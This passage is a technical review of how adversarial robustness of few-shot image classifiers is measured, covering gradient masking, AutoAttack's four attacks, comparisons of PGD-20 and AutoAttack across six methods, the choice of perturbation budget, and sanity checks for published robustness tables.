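Extreme logits are one cause of gradient masking, in which a model has adversarial examples within the budget but its gradients don't lead the attack to them. Other causes include operations without a useful derivative, random components, and a loss that rises and falls so sharply that the local slope is a poor guide to the loss elsewhere within the budget. Masking can arise as a side effect of training.

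The chain rule shows which kinds of masking a new loss can cure:

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\,\nabla_x z_i$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a sum of the logit gradients $\nabla_x z_i$, which the network determines, weighted by the coefficients $\partial L/\partial z_i$, which the loss determines. When the coefficients vanish, as they do for a very confident classifier, another loss can restore them. Changing the loss doesn't correct misleading logit gradients, so in that case the experimenter needs an attack that works without gradients.

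### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines attacks that tend to fail in different circumstances. *Less is more* describes it as the most used framework for evaluating robustness. The standard version has four attacks, and Croce and Hein fix all of the attacks' settings so that users don't have to tune them.

**APGD on cross-entropy.** Auto-PGD (APGD) is PGD with an adaptive step size and momentum. It begins with steps of 2ε, or 16/255 at the usual budget. In a run of 100 steps, it first checks its progress after step 22, then at shorter and shorter intervals. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far. It does the same if the best loss has stalled since the last check and the step size hasn't just changed. Smaller steps address the cycling seen in fixed-step PGD. For example, a pixel value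 that alternates between 106 and 108 can reach 107 once the steps are small enough.

**APGD on targeted DLR.** A targeted run tries to raise one chosen wrong class t above the true class. Its loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t=\frac{z_t-z_y}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\right)}$$

By default, AutoAttack makes nine such runs of 100 steps, one for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. An image isn't robust if any run makes the classifier mislabel it, even as a class other than the target.

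**FAB**, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. It treats the boundary between the true class and a target class as flat, moves the image slightly past the nearest point on it, and repeats. Each time this causes an error, FAB moves the image back towards the original and searches again. The attack counts as successful only if the smallest error-causing change it finds is within the budget. FAB also tries nine targets by default.

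**Square Attack** uses no gradients. It makes random changes to square patches of the image, keeps those that bring the classifier closer to an error, and is allowed 5,000 queries per image.

As with restarts, an image counts as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four attacks. The code runs the attacks in the order above, each only on the images that the classifier still gets right.

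Croce and Hein's results for four CIFAR-10 models show why the variety of attacks matters. The models are the Atzmon model, the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues, and two defences from 2020, one by Pang and colleagues and one by Xiao and colleagues. The budget is 8/255 for the Mądry and Pang models and 0.031, almost the same, for the other two. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

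| Model | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Atzmon | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

The gradient-based attacks give nearly the same robust accuracy on the Mądry model. On the Pang model, using cross-entropy loss alone would give a robust accuracy of 89.48%, although the true figure is zero. Square Attack lowers the Xiao model's accuracy the most, which suggests that the model's gradients are misleading, while FAB does not lower it at all.

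Across 49 models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case, and by more than 10 points in 13 cases. The targeted DLR attack alone came within 0.3 points of the full AutoAttack result on 19 of the 25 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, though on one model its result was 4.26 points higher. It also had the smallest worst-case gap of AutoAttack's component attacks. It was never as much as 12 points behind the best single attack, while APGD on cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind.

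Models with random components need a different version of AutoAttack, which averages the gradient over 20 computations at each step. Croce and Hein measured a robust accuracy of 26.3% for one such defence, compared with the reported 52.8%.

### Changing nine targets to four

AutoAttack's targeted attacks are set to try nine target classes. This suits CIFAR-10, where every image has nine wrong classes, but a 5-way episode has only four. The code ranks the classes by score and targets them in order, starting with the second. If any image is still classified correctly after four targets, the code looks for a sixth class, which doesn't exist, and the run stops with an error.

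The experimenter therefore has to set the number of targets to four in both targeted attacks, APGD and FAB, and has to do so after creating the AutoAttack object, because creating the standard version sets both numbers to nine. Using four targets doesn't weaken the test, since four runs cover all the wrong classes, just as nine do on CIFAR-10.

In Torchattacks, targeted APGD and FAB both assume ten classes by default. Targeted APGD therefore tries nine target classes, and a 5-way test has to set its number of classes to 5. Both attacks run for 10 steps by default, compared with 100 in AutoAttack, so a report should name the implementation as well as the attack.

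Targeted DLR uses the fourth-largest logit, so it is undefined in a 3-way task, and plain DLR is undefined in a 2-way task. Dropping the attacks that use these losses would leave a weaker ensemble that should not be called AutoAttack. Evaluators could substitute the CW loss, which needs only two classes, but they should then report the substitution.

Each episode also has its own classifier, so the experimenter must run AutoAttack again after every adaptation. With four targets, an image that resists every attack goes through 900 steps of gradient-based attack and 5,000 queries from Square Attack. If half of 150,000 query images remain correctly classified when Square Attack, the last attack, begins, it alone needs about 375 million classifier evaluations. This amount of computation may help explain why many few-shot papers report only PGD.

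### PGD-20, CW and AutoAttack on six few-shot methods

The 2024 RESISTANCE paper offers the broadest comparison. Dong and colleagues tested six methods against PGD-20, CW and AutoAttack at 8/255 on three datasets, with one and five shots, over 2,000 episodes. They used two backbones, ResNet-12 and the 64-channel four-layer network, here called Conv-4. The six methods were the five already introduced and ST, which, like GR, trains on all the training classes at once.

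The table gives their accuracies, in per cent, on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet with ResNet-12. The last column is the drop from PGD-20 to AutoAttack, in percentage points.

| Method | Clean | PGD-20 | CW | AutoAttack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQ | 64.47 | 30.80 | 29.62 | 25.72 | 5.08 |
| R-MAML | 62.75 | 45.78 | 43.88 | 36.12 | 9.66 |
| ST | 61.65 | 47.85 | 45.98 | 45.23 | 2.62 |
| GR | 64.60 | 50.71 | 47.52 | 47.59 | 3.12 |
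| DFSL | 64.95 | 50.83 | 47.23 | 46.50 | 4.33 |
| RESISTANCE | 68.79 | 53.84 | 51.47 | 50.52 | 3.32 |

R-MAML's robust accuracy is 21% lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, and AQ's is 16% lower, while GR and RESISTANCE each lose about 6%, so no fixed correction could convert PGD results into AutoAttack results. Over all 72 combinations of method, dataset, shots and backbone, the median drop is about 3.1 points, but the largest is 13.41, and the four largest are all for R-MAML. In one case, accuracy is higher under AutoAttack than under PGD-20, which shouldn't happen if both attacks work properly on the same images.

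The CW column helps separate the effect of the loss from that of the other attacks. In tables like this one, "CW" usually means PGD on the CW loss. If so, changing the loss accounts for 3.60 of the 4.33 points that DFSL loses and for all of GR's drop, but for only 1.18 of AQ's 5.08 points and 1.90 of R-MAML's 9.66. The rest must come from adaptive steps, targeted runs, FAB, Square Attack or the combination of their successes. Dong and colleagues don't give separate results for AutoAttack's parts, so the tables don't show which of these mattered.

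On CIFAR-FS with Conv-4, R-MAML's 1-shot robust accuracy is 27.61% under PGD-20, 27.12% under CW and 15.39% under AutoAttack. Its 5-shot robust accuracy is 32.66%, 31.47% and 19.25%, respectively. PGD and CW nearly agree in both tests, but judging by AutoAttack, their figures are more than 11 points too high. This fits gradient masking, though a poor step size or too few steps could also produce it. Either way, the agreement between PGD and CW isn't independent confirmation, because both attacks follow the same network's gradients.

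The exact drops are somewhat uncertain. The PGD-20 figures for AQ and GR on Mini-ImageNet and CIFAR-FS match those in the 2022 GR paper to the second decimal, so Dong and colleagues probably took them from it. The AutoAttack runs may then have used different episodes, and part of a small drop may be due to chance. Dong and colleagues also don't say how they set the number of target classes for their five-class tasks. AutoAttack's default of nine is too many, so they must have changed it, used another implementation or left out the targeted attacks. Leaving those attacks out would make the AutoAttack figures too high.

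### Changes of rank

The twelve test settings contain 180 pairs of methods. Ten pairs, across eight settings, change order between PGD-20 and AutoAttack. Each cell below gives the robust accuracies of the two methods in the order named.

| Setting | Methods | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS, 1-shot, Conv-4 | R-MAML, AQ | 27.61, 26.33 | 15.39, 25.04 |
| FC100, 1-shot, ResNet-12 | AQ, R-MAML | 19.44, 18.48 | 17.14, 17.57 |
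| Mini-ImageNet, 1-shot, Conv-4 | GR, RESISTANCE | 28.37, 28.26 | 23.83, 25.15 |
| Mini-ImageNet, 1-shot, Conv-4 | ST, R-MAML | 27.46, 25.69 | 22.71, 22.97 |
| Mini-ImageNet, 5-shot, Conv-4 | R-MAML, ST | 34.19, 33.23 | 28.31, 29.07 |
| Mini-ImageNet, 5-shot, ResNet-12 | DFSL, GR | 50.83, 50.71 | 46.50, 47.59 |
| CIFAR-FS, 1-shot, ResNet-12 | DFSL, GR | 39.37, 39.29 | 35.71, 35.76 |
| CIFAR-FS, 5-shot, ResNet-12 | DFSL, GR | 53.90, 52.66 | 50.64, 50.91 |
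| FC100, 1-shot, ResNet-12 | DFSL, GR | 25.20, 25.05 | 21.09, 21.94 |
| FC100, 5-shot, ResNet-12 | DFSL, GR | 34.63, 34.27 | 30.97, 30.98 |

On CIFAR-FS, R-MAML leads AQ by 1.28 points under PGD-20 but trails it by 9.65 points under AutoAttack. This change is far too large to be chance, and a reader with only the PGD-20 figures would choose the wrong method.

DFSL and GR are much closer. On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, DFSL leads by 0.12 points under PGD-20, effectively a tie, and GR leads by 1.09 points under AutoAttack. Some other differences are as small as 0.01 points. But the direction is consistent with ResNet-12, where DFSL leads in five of the six settings under PGD-20 and GR leads in all six under AutoAttack. The safest reading is that PGD-20 slightly overstates DFSL's robustness relative to GR's, and that the two methods are about equally robust in most of these tests.

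RESISTANCE comes first in eleven of the twelve settings under PGD-20 and in all twelve under AutoAttack, so the paper's main conclusion doesn't depend on which of these attacks is used. The size of the improvement differs a little between them. On 5-shot CIFAR-FS with ResNet-12, the complete method beats the paper's own baseline by 14.66 points under PGD-20 and 12.92 under AutoAttack.

### Cheaper attacks and newer ensembles

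Much of the work since 2020 has tried to match AutoAttack with less computation. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) criticises choosing target classes by the classifier's confidence. With a better choice of targets, its attack runs five times faster than AutoAttack, and on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet it fools the classifier on every image that AutoAttack does and on some others. Those datasets have far more wrong classes than AutoAttack can try. A 5-way task has only four, and the experimenter can try them all, so better targeting could save time there but can't reach classes that AutoAttack misses.

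Another approach is to improve the untargeted attack. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) describes an attack that starts with cross-entropy and then switches to a different loss. The paper reports that this single untargeted attack is almost as effective as the targeted version of APGD and takes little compute. Such an attack would be useful in few-shot tests, where the experimenter has to attack thousands of separate classifiers.

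In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) build ensembles from attacks that, like FAB, look for the smallest successful change to each image. If d(x) is the smallest change that any attack in the ensemble finds for image x, robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of images with d(x) greater than ε. One run therefore gives robust accuracy at every budget. They build an ensemble using 17 models, repeatedly giving more computation to whichever attack improves the results most for the computation it uses, and then test the ensemble on 13 other models.

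For ℓ∞ perturbations, the largest ensemble in Scionis and colleagues' work has 12,000 queries per image, counting each forward or backward pass as one query. It gives 7,500 to variants of APGD, split between cross-entropy and DLR. Nearly all the extra APGD runs are random restarts, and targeted runs receive only 100 queries. Croce and Hein had found targeted runs more effective than restarts on nearly all their CIFAR and ImageNet models. Together, the results suggest that the best mixture of attacks depends on what the experimenter wants to measure. They don't directly conflict, since Scionis and colleagues optimise for the smallest change over a range of budgets.

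At the standard ℓ∞ budgets, the new ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on five of the 13 test models and was 0.2 points weaker on average. It did better under the ℓ2 norm, which measures the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Under this norm it was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 models and reduced robust accuracy by a further 1.5 points on average. For one ImageNet model, robust accuracy fell from 20.3% to 15.5%, so even an AutoAttack figure can be several points too high.

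All the attacks in these ensembles use gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the ensembles can't faithfully evaluate defences that obscure their gradients, and suggest adding gradient-free attacks. A few-shot model with a pattern like R-MAML's on CIFAR-FS would still need to be tested with Square Attack or a similar method.

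## The size of the allowed perturbation

The comparison of six methods under PGD-20, CW and AutoAttack kept the perturbation budget at 8/255. Increasing the budget can lower robust accuracy more than switching to a stronger attack. On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet with ResNet-12, replacing PGD-20 with AutoAttack lowered AQ's robust accuracy by 5.08 points, while doubling the PGD budget from 4/255 to 8/255 lowered it by 17.71 points.

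### What ε means in pixel values

Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and most code divides these numbers by 255 before using them.

| Budget | On a scale of 0 to 1 | Range for a value of 100 | Whole-number levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.0078 | 98 to 102 | 5 |
| 4/255 | 0.0157 | 96 to 104 | 9 |
| 8/255 | 0.0314 | 92 to 108 | 17 |

Researchers write the same budget as 8/255, 0.031 or 8. Wang and colleagues use both "2/255" and "2" in their R-MAML paper. This is harmless if the reader knows the scale, but papers do sometimes contain conversion errors. The first version of the DFSL paper, *Defensive Few-shot Adversarial Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019), uses pixel values from 0 to 1 and test budgets of 0.003, 0.007 and 0.01. It equates 0.01 with a change of 4 on the 0–255 scale, but the correct figure is 2.55. The smallest budget is 0.77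 of one level, so an image saved in whole numbers could not store a change that small. The attack works on decimals, however, and it still cut the accuracy of an ordinarily trained learner from 70.88% to 19.33%.

At the other extreme, Lee and colleagues report results for ANROT-HELANet at ε up to 0.30. Their formula applies ε to feature maps, but a reader who sees only the results table could think 0.30 means a visible change of about 76/255 to pixel values.

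Normalisation causes a less visible error. Before an image enters the network, the code usually subtracts the mean μ of each colour channel and divides by its standard deviation σ:

$$x'=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \delta'=\frac{\delta}{\sigma}$$

For ImageNet photographs on the 0–1 scale, the standard deviation σ is about 0.225. If the experimenter attacks the normalised image x′ with a limit of 8/255, the original image changes by at most 0.225 × 8/255, or 1.8/255. The paper would then report robust accuracy at 8/255 after testing at less than a quarter of that limit. To allow a change of 8/255 in the original image, the limit on x′ should be about 0.139.

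The step size needs the same conversion. If the experimenter converts ε but leaves α at 2/255, each step moves a real pixel value by only 0.45/255. PGD-20 can then move it by 9/255 in total, barely enough to reach the edge of the budget from the original image. Other scalings cause similar problems. With pixel values between −1 and 1, a limit of 8/255 is really 4/255 on the 0-to-1 scale.

Errors that make the budget too small are more dangerous than errors that make it too large, because the result looks like a good defence. If an experimenter applies ε = 8 to pixel values between 0 and 1, the attacker can replace the whole picture, and the collapse in accuracy makes the mistake obvious. One way to avoid both kinds of error is to make normalisation the first layer of the classifier, so that the attack only handles values between 0 and 1.

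### The same budget at different resolutions

An ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel value separately, so the total change it allows grows with the number of values, d. Measured by the ℓ2 norm, the largest possible change is

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\delta_i^2}\ \le\ \varepsilon\sqrt{d}$$

The two sides are equal when every value moves by the full ε.

| Colour image | Values (d) | ℓ2 length at 2/255 | At 4/255 | At 8/255 |
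|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 (CIFAR-FS, FC100) | 3,072 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 1.74 |
| 84×84 (Mini-ImageNet) | 21,168 | 1.14 | 2.28 | 4.56 |
| 224×224 (common for ImageNet) | 150,528 | 3.04 | 6.09 | 12.17 |

At the same ε, an attacker can move a Mini-ImageNet picture 2.6 times as far in ℓ2 distance as a CIFAR-FS picture. This could make Mini-ImageNet the harder test when the loss is linear within the budget. In that case, the attack raises the loss by at most ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. If those entries are similar in size, the sum is about √d times the gradient's ℓ2 length, so a network that takes larger images would be more exposed than one with a gradient of equal length that takes smaller images.

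But the gradients need not have equal length, and a larger picture helps the attacker only if the network relies on the extra detail. If we enlarge a 32×32 picture to 64×64 by copying each pixel into a 2×2 block, and the classifier first averages each block, the ℓ2 length of the largest allowed change doubles. The average of four changes of at most ε is still at most ε, so the attacker can achieve exactly what was possible before, and robust accuracy stays the same.

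The published figures don't show a consistent effect of resolution either. In Dong and colleagues' 5-shot AutoAttack results for ResNet-12 at 8/255, GR keeps 74% of its clean accuracy on Mini-ImageNet and 76% on CIFAR-FS, which has smaller images. AQ keeps 40% and 63%, but R-MAML keeps 58% and 42%. The two datasets also differ in their classes and picture quality, so this comparison is a weak test of the effect of resolution, but it is enough to rule out a simple correction by √d.

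Researchers mostly choose budgets by convention. Scionis and colleagues use 8/255 as the reference for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, while *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) calls 2/255 and 4/255 "higher attack budgets" for its CLIP models. Image content matters as well as image size, because a thick pen stroke on a blank background stays visible under changes that would hide the texture of a coat. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) describes networks trained at 8/255 on Fashion-MNIST, 16/255 on KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and 24/255 on QMNIST (handwritten digits), although all three datasets contain 28×28 greyscale images.

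### Accuracy from 4/255 to 16/255

In their 2022 paper, Dong and colleagues tested AQ, R-MAML and GR on Mini-ImageNet with ResNet-12, using PGD at four budgets. The table also includes clean accuracy (ε = 0). All figures are percentages.

| Shots | Method | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AQ | 41.89 | 31.19 | 20.53 | 9.22 | 4.62 |
| 1 | R-MAML | 37.52 | 35.22 | 27.46 | 23.74 | 20.25 |
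| 1 | GR | 45.81 | 40.70 | 35.18 | 31.89 | 28.05 |
| 5 | AQ | 64.47 | 48.51 | 30.80 | 15.42 | 8.13 |
| 5 | R-MAML | 62.75 | 54.53 | 45.78 | 41.75 | 38.25 |
| 5 | GR | 64.60 | 57.12 | 50.71 | 47.39 | 42.43 |

GR ranks first in every column, but its margin depends on the perturbation budget. Its 5-shot lead over AQ grows from 0.13 points on clean images to 8.61 at 4/255, 19.91 at 8/255 and 34.30 at 16/255. Depending on which of these results it reported, a paper could truthfully describe GR as slightly better than AQ or as five times as robust.

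At perturbations of 12/255 and above, AQ's accuracy falls below the 20% that a constant answer would score. It is useless as a classifier there, and the difference between 15% and 8% has little practical meaning. These figures do at least confirm that the attack can find errors when the allowed perturbation is large.

Dong and colleagues attribute the steep drops to episodic training, which they think overfits a model to its training classes. The table supports this for AQ but hardly for R-MAML, which also trains on episodes. Between 4/255 and 16/255, AQ loses 40.38 points in the 5-shot test, R-MAML loses 16.28 and GR loses 14.69. AQ and R-MAML differ much more than R-MAML and GR do, so something other than episodic training must contribute to the steep drops.

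The attack may also be weaker relative to the budget at the right of the table. The paper's PGD takes 20 steps of 2/255. If those settings stayed the same at 16/255, a pixel value would need 16 of the 20 steps to cross its permitted range, compared with eight at 8/255. Accuracy can therefore decline slowly because the model is robust or because the attack uses the larger budget poorly. The kernel-machine study instead scales the step size with the budget, taking 100 steps of ε/10, so the attack's total movement is ten times the budget at every ε.

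### The order of GR and DFSL

AutoAttack does not use the fixed step size, since its APGD attacks start with steps of 2ε. In the 2024 RESISTANCE paper, Dong and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, 6/255, 10/255 and 12/255, again with ResNet-12. The 8/255 values below come from the paper's main results.

| Dataset, shots | Method | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
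| Mini-ImageNet, 1 | R-MAML | 31.67 | 28.65 | 24.14 | 25.08 | 23.89 |
| Mini-ImageNet, 1 | GR | 35.77 | 33.75 | 32.61 | 28.01 | 26.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet, 1 | DFSL | 36.39 | 33.98 | 31.62 | 26.83 | 25.27 |
| Mini-ImageNet, 1 | RESISTANCE | 39.24 | 37.06 | 33.71 | 29.76 | 27.65 |
| Mini-ImageNet, 5 | R-MAML | 47.21 | 42.94 | 36.12 | 35.73 | 32.75 |
| Mini-ImageNet, 5 | GR | 52.63 | 50.95 | 47.59 | 44.99 | 40.92 |
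| Mini-ImageNet, 5 | DFSL | 53.45 | 50.42 | 46.50 | 43.08 | 38.69 |
| Mini-ImageNet, 5 | RESISTANCE | 58.57 | 54.85 | 50.52 | 47.33 | 44.10 |
| CIFAR-FS, 1 | R-MAML | 30.96 | 27.16 | 25.27 | 22.81 | 21.30 |
| CIFAR-FS, 1 | GR | 40.04 | 36.85 | 35.76 | 33.23 | 31.14 |
| CIFAR-FS, 1 | DFSL | 41.12 | 37.45 | 35.71 | 32.98 | 29.19 |
| CIFAR-FS, 1 | RESISTANCE | 46.07 | 43.39 | 41.57 | 38.57 | 36.01 |
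| CIFAR-FS, 5 | R-MAML | 40.43 | 34.91 | 27.77 | 26.12 | 25.06 |
| CIFAR-FS, 5 | GR | 55.82 | 52.98 | 50.91 | 48.47 | 47.46 |
| CIFAR-FS, 5 | DFSL | 56.92 | 53.20 | 50.64 | 48.03 | 45.66 |
| CIFAR-FS, 5 | RESISTANCE | 64.18 | 61.35 | 58.76 | 56.18 | 52.35 |

RESISTANCE is ahead in every setting, and the second-best method depends on the perturbation budget. On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, DFSL leads GR at 4/255 (53.45% to 52.63%), but GR leads at 6/255 (50.95% to 50.42%) and at every larger budget tested. The next table gives DFSL's accuracy minus GR's, in percentage points.

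| Dataset, shots | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, 1 | 0.62 | 0.23 | −0.99 | −1.18 | −1.04 |
| Mini-ImageNet, 5 | 0.82 | −0.53 | −1.09 | −1.91 | −2.23 |
| CIFAR-FS, 1 | 1.08 | 0.60 | −0.05 | −0.25 | −1.95 |
| CIFAR-FS, 5 | 1.10 | 0.22 | −0.27 | −0.44 | −1.80 |

The RESISTANCE tables have no error margins, but sampling error can be estimated from the 2022 paper, which gives 95% intervals for GR under PGD-20, also over 2,000 episodes. With ResNet-12, they are ±0.40 points on Mini-ImageNet and ±0.46 to ±0.48 on CIFAR-FS. If GR and DFSL each had such an interval here and ran on separate episodes, the interval for their difference would be √2 times as wide, about ±0.57 on Mini-ImageNet and up to ±0.68 on CIFAR-FS. By that standard, DFSL's lead at 4/255 and GR's lead at 12/255 exceed sampling error in all four settings. None of the gaps at 6/255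 does, so the table doesn't show exactly where GR overtakes DFSL.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow. Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, point out that the usual method lets the same image appear in many episodes. The interval then accounts for variation in which episodes are drawn, but not in which images the dataset contains. Mini-ImageNet has 12,000 test images, and 2,000 episodes with 75 queries each use 150,000, so the average image is queried more than twelve times. DFSL's 0.62-point lead in the 1-shot test could easily disappear on new images. The four settings also aren't independent confirmations, because GR uses one trained network for both the 1-shot and the 5-shot tests.

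The crossing is more believable because its direction is steady and it has a possible cause. The RESISTANCE paper starts from the observation that models trained on episodes and models trained on all classes at once lose accuracy differently as ε grows. Dong and colleagues think that episodic training leaves each class's features in several clusters, some of which overlap with other classes, whereas training on all classes at once separates the classes more widely and so forces the attacker to make larger changes. DFSL trains on episodes and GR on all classes, so this account would predict the crossing. A difference of a point or two hardly matters when choosing between the two methods.

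On 1-shot Mini-ImageNet, R-MAML's accuracy rises from 24.14% at 8/255 to 25.08% at 10/255, although true robust accuracy can't rise as the allowed perturbation grows. In the 5-shot test, its accuracy drops by 6.82 points from 6/255 to 8/255 but by only 0.39 points from 8/255 to 10/255. The 8/255 values may come from a separate run with different episodes or attack settings. Readers couldn't detect this problem in a paper that reported only 8/255.

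### Training budget and test budget

Adversarial training also has a perturbation budget, the ε in its inner maximization, which can differ from the test budget. Dong and colleagues trained GR at 8/255 and tested it at budgets from 4/255 to 16/255. Wang and colleagues trained R-MAML at 2/255 on Mini-ImageNet and plotted its 1-shot accuracy for test budgets from 0 to 10/255. Li and colleagues drew a new training budget between 0 and 0.01 for every training episode.

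Training with a larger perturbation budget usually lowers clean accuracy, because the classifier has to give the same answer over a wider region around each image. In the 1-shot tests of Wang and colleagues, R-MAML trained at 2/255 scored 2.78 points lower than ordinary MAML on clean Mini-ImageNet images. On CIFAR-FS, where they trained at 8/255, the gap was 11.31 points. The dataset changed along with the budget, so the comparison only suggests how large the effect may be.

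When the test budget is smaller than the training budget, training has sacrificed some accuracy for protection that the test doesn't measure, and a model trained at a smaller ε would probably score higher. When the test ε is 0, ordinary training usually gives the highest accuracy. When the test budget is larger, the attacker can use changes that the training never penalised, but accuracy doesn't necessarily collapse. GR's 5-shot AutoAttack accuracy on Mini-ImageNet falls by 3.36 points from 6/255 to 8/255, 2.60 from 8/255 to 10/255 and 4.07 from 10/255 to 12/255, with no sudden drop at its training budget.

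The mismatch can still distort a comparison. If one method trains at 2/255 and another at 8/255, a test at 8/255 favours the second even if the training procedures are equally good. However, testing only at the training budget can understate the benefit of a change in training. Wang and colleagues compared plain R-MAML with a version that uses extra unlabelled images and TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for an image and its attacked copy. At 2/255, the training budget for both, the TRADES version led by 2.47 points, 25.51% to 23.04%, and its lead grew as the test budget increased.

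Their results also show how easily a reader can overlook the budget. AQ's 1-shot robust accuracy is similar on Mini-ImageNet (24.9%) and CIFAR-FS (26.34%), even though the CIFAR-FS attack could change each pixel value by up to four times as much.

### One budget or a curve

Some researchers conclude that robust accuracy should always be reported as a curve over the perturbation budget ε. Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed replacing single-budget figures with such curves. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) recommends them as the standard tool, on the grounds that the choice of budget can heavily bias a ranking of classifiers and that a suitable budget depends on the data.

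Scionis and colleagues have since measured how much the rankings change with the perturbation budget. They used AutoAttack to rank 20 CIFAR-10 defences and 10 ImageNet defences at a series of budgets. Under the ℓ2 norm, 17 of the CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places across the range. Under the ℓ∞ norm, all 10 ImageNet defences moved by at least two places.

Ranks exaggerate small differences, though. Scionis and colleagues used 1,000 images per model, and an accuracy near 50% on that many images has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so closely matched defences can swap places by chance. They observed only one pair of defences whose ℓ∞ curves cross beyond the reference budget, so most of the ℓ∞ changes in rank presumably happen at smaller budgets or among near-ties. Almost all few-shot papers use ℓ∞, and across the nonzero budgets in the tables above, the only clear change of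 order is between GR and DFSL, which are nearly equal. AQ and R-MAML also change places, by a wide margin, between clean images and 4/255, but a paper that reports clean accuracy and robust accuracy at 8/255 already shows that change.

Curves also have drawbacks. Each extra budget requires another full attack on every episode, which takes a lot of computation with AutoAttack. Minimum-norm attacks, such as those in the ensembles of Scionis and colleagues, give the whole curve in one run, but they have to be strong at every budget. A fixed reference budget also protects readers from researchers who test at ten budgets and highlight the one that suits their method. Part of a curve may also be irrelevant because the changes are large enough to hide the object or because accuracy has fallen below the constant-answer baseline.

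Replacing the curve with the area under it avoids choosing a single ε but hides how accuracy changes with ε. Between 4/255 and 12/255 on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, the AutoAttack curve averages 47.6% for GR and 46.5% for DFSL, which hides DFSL's lead at 4/255. The comparison also depends on the range, and extending it down to clean images roughly halves GR's advantage. Scionis and colleagues rank defences by such an area but acknowledge that it can't show whether a model is better against small perturbations or large ones.

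For few-shot work, testing at a few budgets on either side of the training budget gives most of the benefit of testing at many. Experimenters can attack the same episodes at each budget, from smallest to largest, and count any image misclassified at one budget as misclassified at all larger ones, since a perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255. This saves only some of the computation, because the images that resist take the longest to attack, but it prevents measured accuracy from rising with ε, as R-MAML's did.

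## Signs in published tables that an attack did not work

A reader can spot problems like R-MAML's rise in accuracy between 8/255 and 10/255 without running any code, because the figures from a sound evaluation must satisfy certain relations. Some of these relations are logically necessary, while others hold only if the attacks work about as well as they usually do.

### Strict and expected relations

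*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. The paper also lists five behaviours that indicate masked gradients, and Carlini and colleagues included similar checks in their 2019 advice for evaluating any defence. The table combines these signs with two relations that follow from how restarts and AutoAttack count errors.

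| Relation | Reason | Strict or expected |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty restarts do at least as much damage as one | An image has to survive every run | Strict if the single run is one of the twenty |
| AutoAttack does at least as much damage as any attack in it | An image has to survive all four | Strict on the same images |
| A larger budget does at least as much damage | It allows every smaller change | Strict for true robust accuracy, expected for measured accuracy |
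| At half the pixel scale, 5-way accuracy is at most 20% | The attacker can turn every image the same grey | Strict for true robust accuracy; a higher measured figure proves that the attack failed |
| PGD does at least as much damage as FGSM | PGD recomputes the gradient as it goes | Expected |
| White-box attacks do at least as much damage as black-box ones | An attacker who knows the network can ignore its gradients | Strict for the best possible attacks, expected for any actual pair |
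| Random changes find no errors that PGD missed | Gradients should guide the search better than chance | Expected |

The first two relations are cases of one inequality. Let $c_a(x)$ be 1 if the classifier is still right about image x after attack a, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x\in Q}\min_a c_a(x)\ \le\ \min_a\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x\in Q}c_a(x)$$

Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an image as robust only if it survives every attack, rather than reporting the accuracy under the single most damaging attack.

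In an episode with 15 queries for each of five classes, replacing every query with the same grey image leaves accuracy at exactly 20%, because the classifier has to give that image one label, which is right for 15 of the 75 queries. With a budget of 255/255, the attacker can replace any image with a picture from another class, so accuracy should reach zero unless the classifier gives every image the same label.

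PGD as experimenters usually run it is not always stronger than FGSM, although Carlini and colleagues call iterative attacks "strictly more powerful" than single-step ones. From a random start, PGD-20 may never reach the image that FGSM produces, so it can miss an error that FGSM finds. Similarly, AutoAttack doesn't contain PGD-20, so robust accuracy can be higher under AutoAttack than under PGD-20. That would be surprising, though, because AutoAttack contains APGD. When Croce and Hein compared APGD with fixed-step PGD with momentum, APGD reached a higher loss for every number of steps and almost always a lower robust accuracy.

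### From an impossible figure to a faulty line of code

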